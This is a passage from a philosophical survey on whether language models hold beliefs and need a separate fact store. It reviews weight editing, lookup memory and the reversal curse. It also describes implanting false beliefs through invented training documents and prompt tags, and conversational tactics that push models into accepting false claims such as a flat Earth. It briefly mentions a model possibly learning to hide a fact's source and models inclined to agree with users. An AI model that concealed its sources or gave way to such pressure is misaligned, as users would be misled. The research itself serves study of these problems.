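The edit also damaged some kinds of recall more than others. Recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly suffered, while the score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Perhaps facts that appear often in the training text come to depend on widely used weights, while rare ones stay closer to memorised strings. If so, weights range from narrowly to widely used, with no line between those that hold facts and those used for reasoning. But this one edit can't rule out a sharper division, because it changed only three layers and some of the surviving recall may come from the others. Merullo and colleagues also say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on low-curvature weights. Such weights might hold precise arithmetic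 mechanisms that few inputs need.

The edited model resembles people with semantic dementia in some ways, since it lost more of its rare facts than its common ones and could still use information supplied to it. But those patients can usually do simple calculations until late in the disease, whereas arithmetic was among the model's worst losses. The comparison is loose because the disease destroys a region of the brain, while the edit removed weights according to how widely the model used them. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that people store arithmetic more separately from their general knowledge than this model does.

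### Circuits for recall and for reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for parts of a model that are more active in recall than in reasoning, or the reverse. They gave 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as OLMo-2 7B. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles in languages that the model had probably seen little of. For instance, they told the model that "Ofi'at kowi'ã lhiyohli" is Chickasaw for "The dog chases the cat", along with a few other sentences, and it had to work out how to say "The cat stinks".

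Switching off the recall parts reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Switching off the reasoning parts reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts reduced each by about 2%. One would expect this pattern if the two abilities were partly separate.

With 30 questions of each kind, though, a loss of 15% is only four or five questions. The division may also reflect subject matter, because the recall questions were mainly about capital cities. Some of the reasoning questions didn't need much reasoning, for example which continent Paris is in if Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. Fartale and colleagues say that early layers mainly support recall and later ones reasoning, but the layers they consistently identified for recall ran from the 3rd to the 25th, and those for reasoning were the 1st, 2nd and 18th. The experiment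 suggests some specialisation but gives little evidence of where it is.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports that a single direction in a small model's activations separated reasoning questions from recall questions with over 99% accuracy. The same worry about subject matter applies here, because a simple classifier using only vocabulary reached 96%. The direction that separated the questions also changed a good deal after further training.

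A model can also become good at reasoning problems without learning as many facts as a larger model. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on far less text than usual. It solved 84.5% of a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 75.5% for a model seven times its size. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 60.7% and the larger model scored 65.8%. Much of the smaller model's training consisted of tasks and worked problems, so it may have had more relevant practice. Wang and colleagues think the result points towards systems in which a small network does the reasoning and a separate store supplies the facts, though their own model has no such store.

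### Networks that look things up

Most language models can already draw on facts stored outside their weights, such as the file that Henry's assistant kept or a searchable collection of documents. But Feldman and colleagues point out that adding documents leaves the facts in the weights unchanged. The two sources can then disagree, as they did when Russin and colleagues gave models statements that reversed a familiar order.

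The Chinese company DeepSeek put a store inside the network itself, in a design called Engram. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how it works:

1. As the network reads each word fragment, it takes the last two or three fragments together, such as the words "New Jersey".
2. A fixed formula turns this sequence into row numbers in a very large table.
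3. The network fetches those rows, which contain numbers set by training, and adds them to its activations at a few of its layers.

So the network doesn't have to use its main weights to work out familiar phrases. In the larger of two versions described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the table holds 18.5 billion of the model's 39.5 billion parameters (weights and other trained numbers). This version needs no more computation than the smaller one, because the network reads only a few rows of the table at a time.

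Engram's table is separate from the rest of the network, and a computer can even keep it in slower, cheaper memory. But its rows are numbers rather than sentences, and Feldman and colleagues say that nobody can directly inspect or edit memories of this kind. Its contents are therefore hard to change one at a time. The table stores what goes with short phrases, so it has no obvious row for the fact that Henry's keys are in the refrigerator.

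*Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested lookup memory of this type on scientific questions. With the memory, one model's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on questions about laboratory procedures but fell from 63% to 56% on one group of chemistry tasks. The fall is not much larger than the variation between runs. Bi and colleagues think the information a model looks up can supply a missing association or interfere with reasoning that would have succeeded without it.

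### A model trained not to memorise

Feldman and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They had an AI model mark the facts in a sample of documents and write a question for each one. In "the capital of New Jersey is Trenton", for example, the marked fact might be "Trenton" and the question "What is the capital of New Jersey?" Smaller models trained on this sample then did the same for the whole training text.

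Training then had two goals. Like any language model, the network learned to predict the next fragment of text, but errors on the marked facts didn't count. It also learned to produce, at the start of each fact, a list of numbers close to the one it produced for the matching question and far from those for other questions. The quantity that training reduced was

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) + 0.25 *C*

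where *p* is the probability that the network gave to fragment *x*ₜ after reading the fragments before it, the sum leaves out the marked facts, and *C* measures how badly the lists for facts and questions match. The network therefore had no direct reason to memorise "Trenton", but a strong reason to learn what to look up in its place.

After training, Feldman and colleagues ran the network over the text again and saved each marked fact with its list of numbers, which produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. When the network reaches a point where a fact belongs, it produces a special marker. The software compares the network's activations at the marker with the saved lists and copies the fact stored with the closest one into the context. The network then continues writing.

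They compared it with an ordinary model that also had 360 million weights and was trained on the same text. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Questions about little-known subjects | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Difficult factual questions | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
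| Accuracy of written biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

A version trained on more text scored 21.7% on the difficult questions, about the same as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, both far larger. The comparison is uneven because the test is meant to measure what models can answer from their weights, but the result shows how little a network needs to store to answer well when it can look things up.

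The scores with lookup switched off show how much factual knowledge stayed in the weights. The ordinary model scored so low on the trivia and the difficult questions that it had hardly any knowledge to move. Statement completion is a better test. The ordinary model got 46.3% right and Co-LMLM without lookup got 27.4%, so the method kept a good part of this knowledge out of the weights, but not all of it. Only marked facts go into the store, so general knowledge, such as what a refrigerator is for, presumably stays in the weights.

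Feldman and colleagues used a standard test in which a model has to forget some invented facts and keep its other abilities. After they removed the entries for those facts, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never had them, and its general abilities didn't decline. A method that retrained an ordinary model's weights to forget the facts made that model worse at other things.

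A person can read the stored text, but the entries aren't quite sentences. One might consist of the word "Trenton" and a list of numbers that only this network can use, so a reader would have to check the source document to see what it says about Trenton. An earlier design by some of the same researchers stored facts in a more sentence-like form, with a subject, a relation and an object, such as New Jersey, capital, Trenton. At the same size, it scored 5.6% on the difficult questions, compared with 21.2% for Co-LMLM. Feldman and colleagues think the newer model does better because it can store a wider range of facts and use the whole preceding text to search for them. Since the range of facts and the search method changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the format alone matters.

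The network's weights also have to hold the information about when to look something up and what to look for. This is a practical version of the point Dennett took from Lewis Carroll, that a reasoner can't keep all its information in the store it consults. The network often made mistakes in looking things up. On questions about little-known subjects, most errors came from fetching the wrong fact, some from not looking anything up, and very few from misusing a fact it had found. Making the model look something up before every answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Further training would also change the activations the network uses to search, so the saved lists might no longer match, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the lists.

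## Whether belief or sound reasoning requires a separate store

Feldman and colleagues had to build a store of facts and train a network to use it, because an ordinary language model does not have one. Some people conclude from this that networks have no beliefs, and others that networks will reason badly. The first conclusion depends on the claim that people need a separate store to have beliefs, and the second on the claim that they need one to reason well.

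### The argument about belief

1. A system has beliefs only if it keeps them in a store separate from the part that reasons with them.
2. Neural networks have no such store.
3. So neural networks have no beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Ramsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Network A by asking whether each belief could have effects of its own. They didn't require beliefs to be in a different place from the reasoning.

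Representationalists need not accept premise 1. Fodor and Pylyshyn did hold that the mind has a memory distinct from its program, but representationalists in general only require a believer to have a representation with the right meaning and to use it as a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that the belief box is a place. If Gallistel is right about the ferret's cerebellum, a single cell both stores an interval and acts on it, so information can be stored without a separate store. A representationalist can therefore reject premise 1 and still doubt that networks have beliefs, because nobody has found sentence-like items in their weights.

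Most connectionists reject premise 1, since they believe people store knowledge in the same connections they use to think. Dispositionalists reject it too. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, seemed to have beliefs about football before anyone knew what was in his head, and learning that he had no separate store wouldn't change that. Schwitzgebel could still deny that a network has beliefs, because he counts feelings such as surprise among a believer's dispositions, and a network may not have feelings.

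Representationalists and connectionists can agree on premise 2 for Network A, and dispositionalists don't need a view about it. The premise is false as a claim about all networks, because Co-LMLM has a store. The curvature study found that recall and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights even in an ordinary language model.

If belief required a separate store, Henry's assistant would, strangely, also believe that his keys are in the refrigerator, because that is in its notes, but not that refrigerators are cold, even though it can explain that fact and use it to plan a picnic. A separate store isn't enough for belief either, since Block's imaginary machine has one, its tape, and hardly seems to believe anything.

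### The parity reply

If human storage is distributed, premise 1 would rule out beliefs in people as well. McClelland and colleagues think the neocortex stores knowledge in the connections that process information. If so, someone who has known for thirty years that Paris is the capital of France stores this fact in the part of the brain they use to think about Paris, and premise 1 implies that they don't believe it. The hippocampus is more like a separate store, so Henry might count as believing what he heard about his keys this morning. But if he used that fact for years, it would gradually pass into his neocortex, and by premise 1 he would stop believing it as it became one of the things he knew best. Few people would accept that, so it seems better to give up premise 1.

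Someone who wants to keep the premise that belief requires a separate store can deny that human storage is distributed. Gallistel's work gives this some support, but the case against belief in networks then depends on an unsettled question in neuroscience. One could also accept that people have no beliefs, or weaken the premise to require only that damage can remove facts while sparing reasoning. Patients with semantic dementia roughly meet this weaker standard, but so does the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, which kept its logical reasoning and lost up to a quarter of its recall.

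The parity reply removes one reason for denying that networks have beliefs, but only if human storage is distributed. Even then, it doesn't show that networks have beliefs. Someone could still deny it for reasons that don't involve a separate store. For example, they could point out that people can learn a fact from hearing it once, have bodies, or are surprised when they turn out to be wrong.

### The argument about reasoning

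1. People reason well because they keep what they know separate from the processes that reason with it.
2. Neural networks don't keep the two separate.
3. So neural networks will reason badly.

This conclusion would follow only if nothing could reason well without the separation. By comparison, sparrows fly because they have feathers, but bats fly without them. Bengio and Hu argued more modestly, using the claim that a language model's knowledge and inference are the same thing to explain why the models of 2023 were unreliable.

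Premise 1 combines a claim about how well people reason with an explanation of it. People reason well in many ways, but they accept bad arguments with believable conclusions and keep using statements they know someone has retracted. These failures are hard to explain if human reasoning is cleanly separate from what people believe.

Fodor and Pylyshyn give the best defence of the explanation. They note that a rule that responds only to the form of "P and Q" works whatever P and Q are about. Connectionists would say that people are good at understanding a scene or a sentence because their knowledge is in the same connections that do the processing. Dispositionalists have no particular view of what makes reasoning good, but they count drawing the obvious conclusions as part of believing something. If networks reasoned badly with a fact, that would also be a reason to say that the networks only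 partly believed it.

Premise 2 is true of how ordinary networks are designed, but only partly true of how they work after training. The conclusion is false as it stands, since language models often exceed human abilities on complex tasks (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*). A defender could answer that the models do so well because they write out their reasoning, and that this text is a store separate from the weights. This answer has some merit, but it makes premise 2 false of these models. The argument is left with a narrower prediction, that a network will use a fact less flexibly when the fact is in its weights than when it is in text the network can reread.

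### What a network's belief would be

Testing this prediction requires some idea of what it would mean for a network to believe a fact. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth. By this they mean a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. It resembles the tags in Gilbert's library, but the model would tag each sentence as it came up and wouldn't need a store of tagged sentences.

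They look inside the model because they think its behaviour is a poor guide. An experimenter can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Its activations, on the other hand, are all open to view. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small program that receives only the model's activations for a sentence and has to say whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

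- *Accuracy*: it should mostly be right about things the model has had every chance to learn.
- *Coherence*: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same result for two wordings of one claim.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use*: the model should draw on it in deciding what to write, so that altering it alters the answers.

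Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to recognise true statements, and the probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but none of the statements contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had detected something that only correlates with truth. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent. There is some evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

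Some people think this search is misguided. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we can't tell how a system reaches its goal just from knowing the goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product. A model could similarly track the truth because that helps it predict text.

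None of the four standards requires a separate store. They concern what happens while a model processes a sentence, so they are closer to a test for occurrent beliefs than for standing ones. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They want one for the practical purpose of checking what a model takes to be true in areas where nobody knows the answer.

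The philosopher David Chalmers wants to identify a model's goals as well as what it takes to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a proposition is the system's goal or just something it expects. He proposes *thought logging*, a program that would examine a network's mechanisms and list its attitudes over time. In a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

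A complete log of a system's attitudes would be impossible, because someone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, or letting people search for the others. He takes a network's standing beliefs to be in its weights and its active judgements to be in its activations, so his account doesn't need a separate store. He also extends the idea of an attitude to cover things like maps. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70, which leaves open whether it has a mind.

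Researchers have read some propositions from activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to represent a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Feng and colleagues used one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the network had linked to which country. Together, the probes produced propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". These propositions are structured somewhat like sentences, with parts that recur in different combinations. But Feng and colleagues found them in activations while the network processed a description of a small made-up world, and weights may store facts in quite a different form.

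Other philosophers start from existing theories of representation or knowledge. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein consider several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. Also in 2024, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have *instrumental knowledge*, gained by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They contrast this with the worldly knowledge that people have, and think that models may recover some worldly knowledge to the extent that predicting text requires a structured model of the world. Their distinction concerns how well knowledge fits the world's structure, and a system could have either kind with or without a separate store.

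### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described a failure they called the *reversal curse*. When asked to name a famous person's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked to name the child, it was right only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one.

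This can happen even in a network with two input units and two output units. Let (1, 0) stand for Tom Cruise and (0, 1) for his mother. Storing the fact by multiplying the cue by the answer sets the weight from the first input to the second output to 1 and leaves the other three at 0. Given (1, 0), the network correctly outputs (0, 1), but given (0, 1), it outputs (0, 0). The link is still in the weights, and running the network from its outputs to its inputs could recover it, but the network never runs that way. A language model is far more complicated, but it is also trained in one direction, to predict each word from the words before it.

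Berglund and colleagues found that models had no such trouble when the statement was in their context. The difference also appears when researchers edit a fact. Chalmers notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may advise people to fly to Rome to see it, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Later work has made the reversal curse look less fundamental. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and the models became much better at questions that reverse a learned fact. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared what models could conclude from facts learned through further training and from the same facts given in context. The models usually drew more kinds of conclusion from facts in context, but they could sometimes reverse a fact learned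 through training if it was part of a larger structure of related facts. Adding conclusions that a model had drawn in context to its training data also helped it use what it learned more flexibly.

People have a milder version of the problem. They can recite the alphabet quickly but have trouble saying it backwards, and many film fans who could name Tom Cruise's mother would probably hesitate to name her son if they heard only her name. But for arbitrary pairs of words, experiments such as Michael Kahana's in 2002 have generally found that people recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Unlike the models that Berglund and colleagues trained, people seem to learn such pairs in both directions at once.

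The reversal curse is the clearest support for the narrower prediction about reasoning, but it doesn't show that a separate store is the remedy. A printed telephone directory is a separate store of sentence-like entries, and it is nearly useless for finding the name that goes with a number. Entries in a store can be looked up in both directions only if something can search it in both directions, and training can give a network's weights some of the same flexibility.

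### Implanting a false belief

Dennett thought that nobody could wire a single false belief into Tom's brain without wiring in many others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried something like this with a language model in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* They gave a model with 70 billion weights 24 false beliefs, one at a time, by putting the claim in its instructions, editing its weights directly, or training it on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim was true.

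One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would use it without prompting, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to test whether the model internally represented the claim as true or false.

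Editing the weights directly worked poorly. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, so the model resembled Tom, who says he has a brother but can't name him. With instructions, the model used the claim widely but often abandoned it under pressure. Training on the documents worked best. Models trained this way used the claim in distantly related subjects and usually defended it against the other model by citing details from the invented world. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason for this, which fits Dennett's idea that a belief needs other beliefs around it.

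The method often failed when the claim conflicted with basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law in physics problems, but identified the law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were similarly divided, and nobody would conclude that he had none.

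Probes that Slocum and colleagues had trained on ordinary facts classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from instructions or documents. In a harder test, they trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods. These detected most of them, and the ones they missed were plausible claims about recent events. However, a probe might detect a claim without the model disbelieving it, because the invented documents had distinctive features, such as more words that express surprise.

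If being in a separate store made something a belief, the facts in a model's instructions should behave more like beliefs than the facts in its weights. In these experiments they behaved less like beliefs. This is a good reason to reject premise 1 of the argument about belief, though models may also have learned to treat instructions as mere claims by a user.

### Facts in the prompt

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied what happens when the context contradicts what a model learned in training. For example, they told models that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital of France. They decoded the models' activations into text throughout the reasoning and counted how often each city came up. They call the competing representations of the answer "beliefs", meaning whatever guides the response, even if the models don't hold it to be true.

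The score in the table is the typical share of decoded activations that mentioned the true answer minus the share that mentioned the false one, so a negative score means the false answer came up more often.

| What the model read before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

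Both models gave the claim more weight when it came from the better source, but Llama kept more of what it had learned in training. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified one of the two representations, the model gave the corresponding answer in 67% to 85% of cases, so the representations help determine its answers. Their definition is very broad, though, because a person who considers a suggestion and rejects it also has a representation of it, but wouldn't normally count as believing it.

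Models can learn to treat claims in the prompt more like their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on invented documents about up to ten thousand false facts. Before each document, they put the fact it assumed in a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on a hundred facts and 86% after ten thousand.

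The tag works much like Schiffer's belief box. It holds sentences that a user can add or delete without changing any weights. The model usually treats these sentences as if it had already learned them, and even invents supporting details. Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether words such as "false" or "wrong" were easy to detect in the model's activations while it answered. These words were easy to detect in the original model when it dealt with a false fact, but not in the trained one.

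Facts in the tag still held up less well than facts in the weights when a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authorities against it. Training the model further not to mention the tag narrowed some of the gaps, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this made their measure harder to trust, because the model might have learned to hide where a fact came from. The model with the tag kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, whereas training a model on one false fact at a time made it worse at this.

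### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist would ignore all of this and ask only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease and predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. They also read games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf.

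For each case, the model was asked for 16 responses, of which three were judgements of how probable the answer was and thirteen were decisions. Some of the decisions presented the same choice in different ways. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability is above 20%, told that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that pays four to one. Someone who cares only about the average result would use the same 20% threshold in all three.

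Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. If *P* is the probability that the model says yes to a decision, they assumed that

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*))

where α and β are constants for that decision. The constants determine how high *z* must be for the model to say yes half the time, and how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, say, a model with a *z* of 0.2 would order the kidney test half the time. At 0.1 it would do so 16% of the time, and at 0.5, 94% of the time.

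Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Predictions for the best models also held up in an area or with a wording of the decision that they hadn't used to fit the constants. Adding another number to describe each case made no detectable difference. Asking a strong model for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses, so Herrmann and Levinstein may have been too pessimistic about learning a model's beliefs from its behaviour.

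Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed higher confidence in a claim to bet on it than to make an equivalent decision, as people may if they dislike risk. The strongest models hardly did this. So if coherent choices are a sign of belief, models have come to have beliefs more fully as they improved, without gaining a separate store for them.

This is the best evidence that attributing beliefs to a language model can be useful, and an interpretationist may think it settles the matter. But a simple program that calculated a patient's risk and applied whatever threshold it was given would also pass the test perfectly, so anyone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour needs other evidence. Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

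Another experiment tested whether the belief *z* belonged to the model or to a single conversation. Two models reasoned about each case five separate times and gave several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Evidence from a different piece of reasoning still usually helped somewhat to predict a model's decisions. A model's beliefs on such questions therefore come partly from its weights, which every conversation shares, and partly from the text of the current conversation.

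### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two believers can give the same answer and still respond differently to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with coins in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who starts with no idea how a coin is weighted and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. But if the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 0.6 in the first case and only to about 0.51 in the second.

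Li and colleagues call the current answer the *content* of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its *weight*. To measure the weight, they gave models evidence about a coin and then *m* new tosses, and calculated

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

where *a* is how much the final answer still depends on the old evidence and *S* how much it depends on the new tosses. An ideal reasoner who had seen 64 tosses and then saw 16 more would have an *a* of 64/82 and an *S* of 16/82, so *w* would be 64.

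One experiment tested nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights. When given a list of 64 tosses, the models treated it as worth between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model. When given only the totals, which are all an ideal reasoner needs, they treated them as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the totals as part of their reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both forms of evidence.

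Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out the weight of that evidence each time by rereading the text. Smolin and Wilder's test would miss this because it looks only at the answers a model gives now. People have a partly similar problem. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

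This gives some support to a modest version of the argument about reasoning, since the models revised their beliefs much better once they had an explicit record of the evidence. But when a model wrote down the wrong total, its answer followed that total. The models made this record themselves, in their context, so the experiment doesn't show that a network needs a built-in store. It also doesn't show how firmly models hold what they learned in training, because all the evidence about the coins was new to them.

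### Core beliefs

Some beliefs matter more than others because much else depends on them. A person who stopped believing that two and two make four would have to give up many other beliefs, while learning that a friend has moved away from Germany changes only one. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) call the first kind *core beliefs* in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, and expect people to keep them even when they cannot answer an argument against them.

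The researchers chose five propositions, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, and that two and two make four. They tested eight language models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then tried to make the model accept the claim without offering any evidence for it. In some conversations, they got the model to agree that it was the user's friend and that friends trust each other, then asked it to trust their claim that the capital was Barcelona. In others, they got it to admit that its knowledge was only a product of statistics, then argued that it therefore couldn't be sure people had landed on the Moon.

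The researchers found ways to make the models either accept the false claims or stop taking a side. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner came to agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 came to agree that the Earth is flat. Some newer models resisted longer, and arguments that had worked on older models failed on them, but the researchers didn't find that any of the five propositions was always safe.

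Sokol and colleagues treat this as evidence that the five propositions aren't core beliefs for these models, at least in conversations like these. They don't claim that the models have no core beliefs. They looked for a conversational path that worked, so their method doesn't show how often a model would give way, or whether it would give up an unimportant belief sooner. They also didn't test people with the same conversations.

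What a model says under pressure from a user may not be a good guide to what it believes. Someone in Moscow who kept quiet about the purges in 1937 might still have thought they were wrong, and training has made many models inclined to agree with users. A dispositionalist would ask whether a model that had conceded that the Earth is flat would then plan a flight route differently. If it still planned the route for a round Earth, the concession would be more like politeness than a change of mind.

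A separate store wouldn't protect a core belief either. In a database, an operator can delete "two and two make four" as easily as the formula about Henry's keys. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that some beliefs are harder to give up because they are connected to so many others. Stored sentences could be connected in this way, but a network that uses the same weights for many facts already has such connections.
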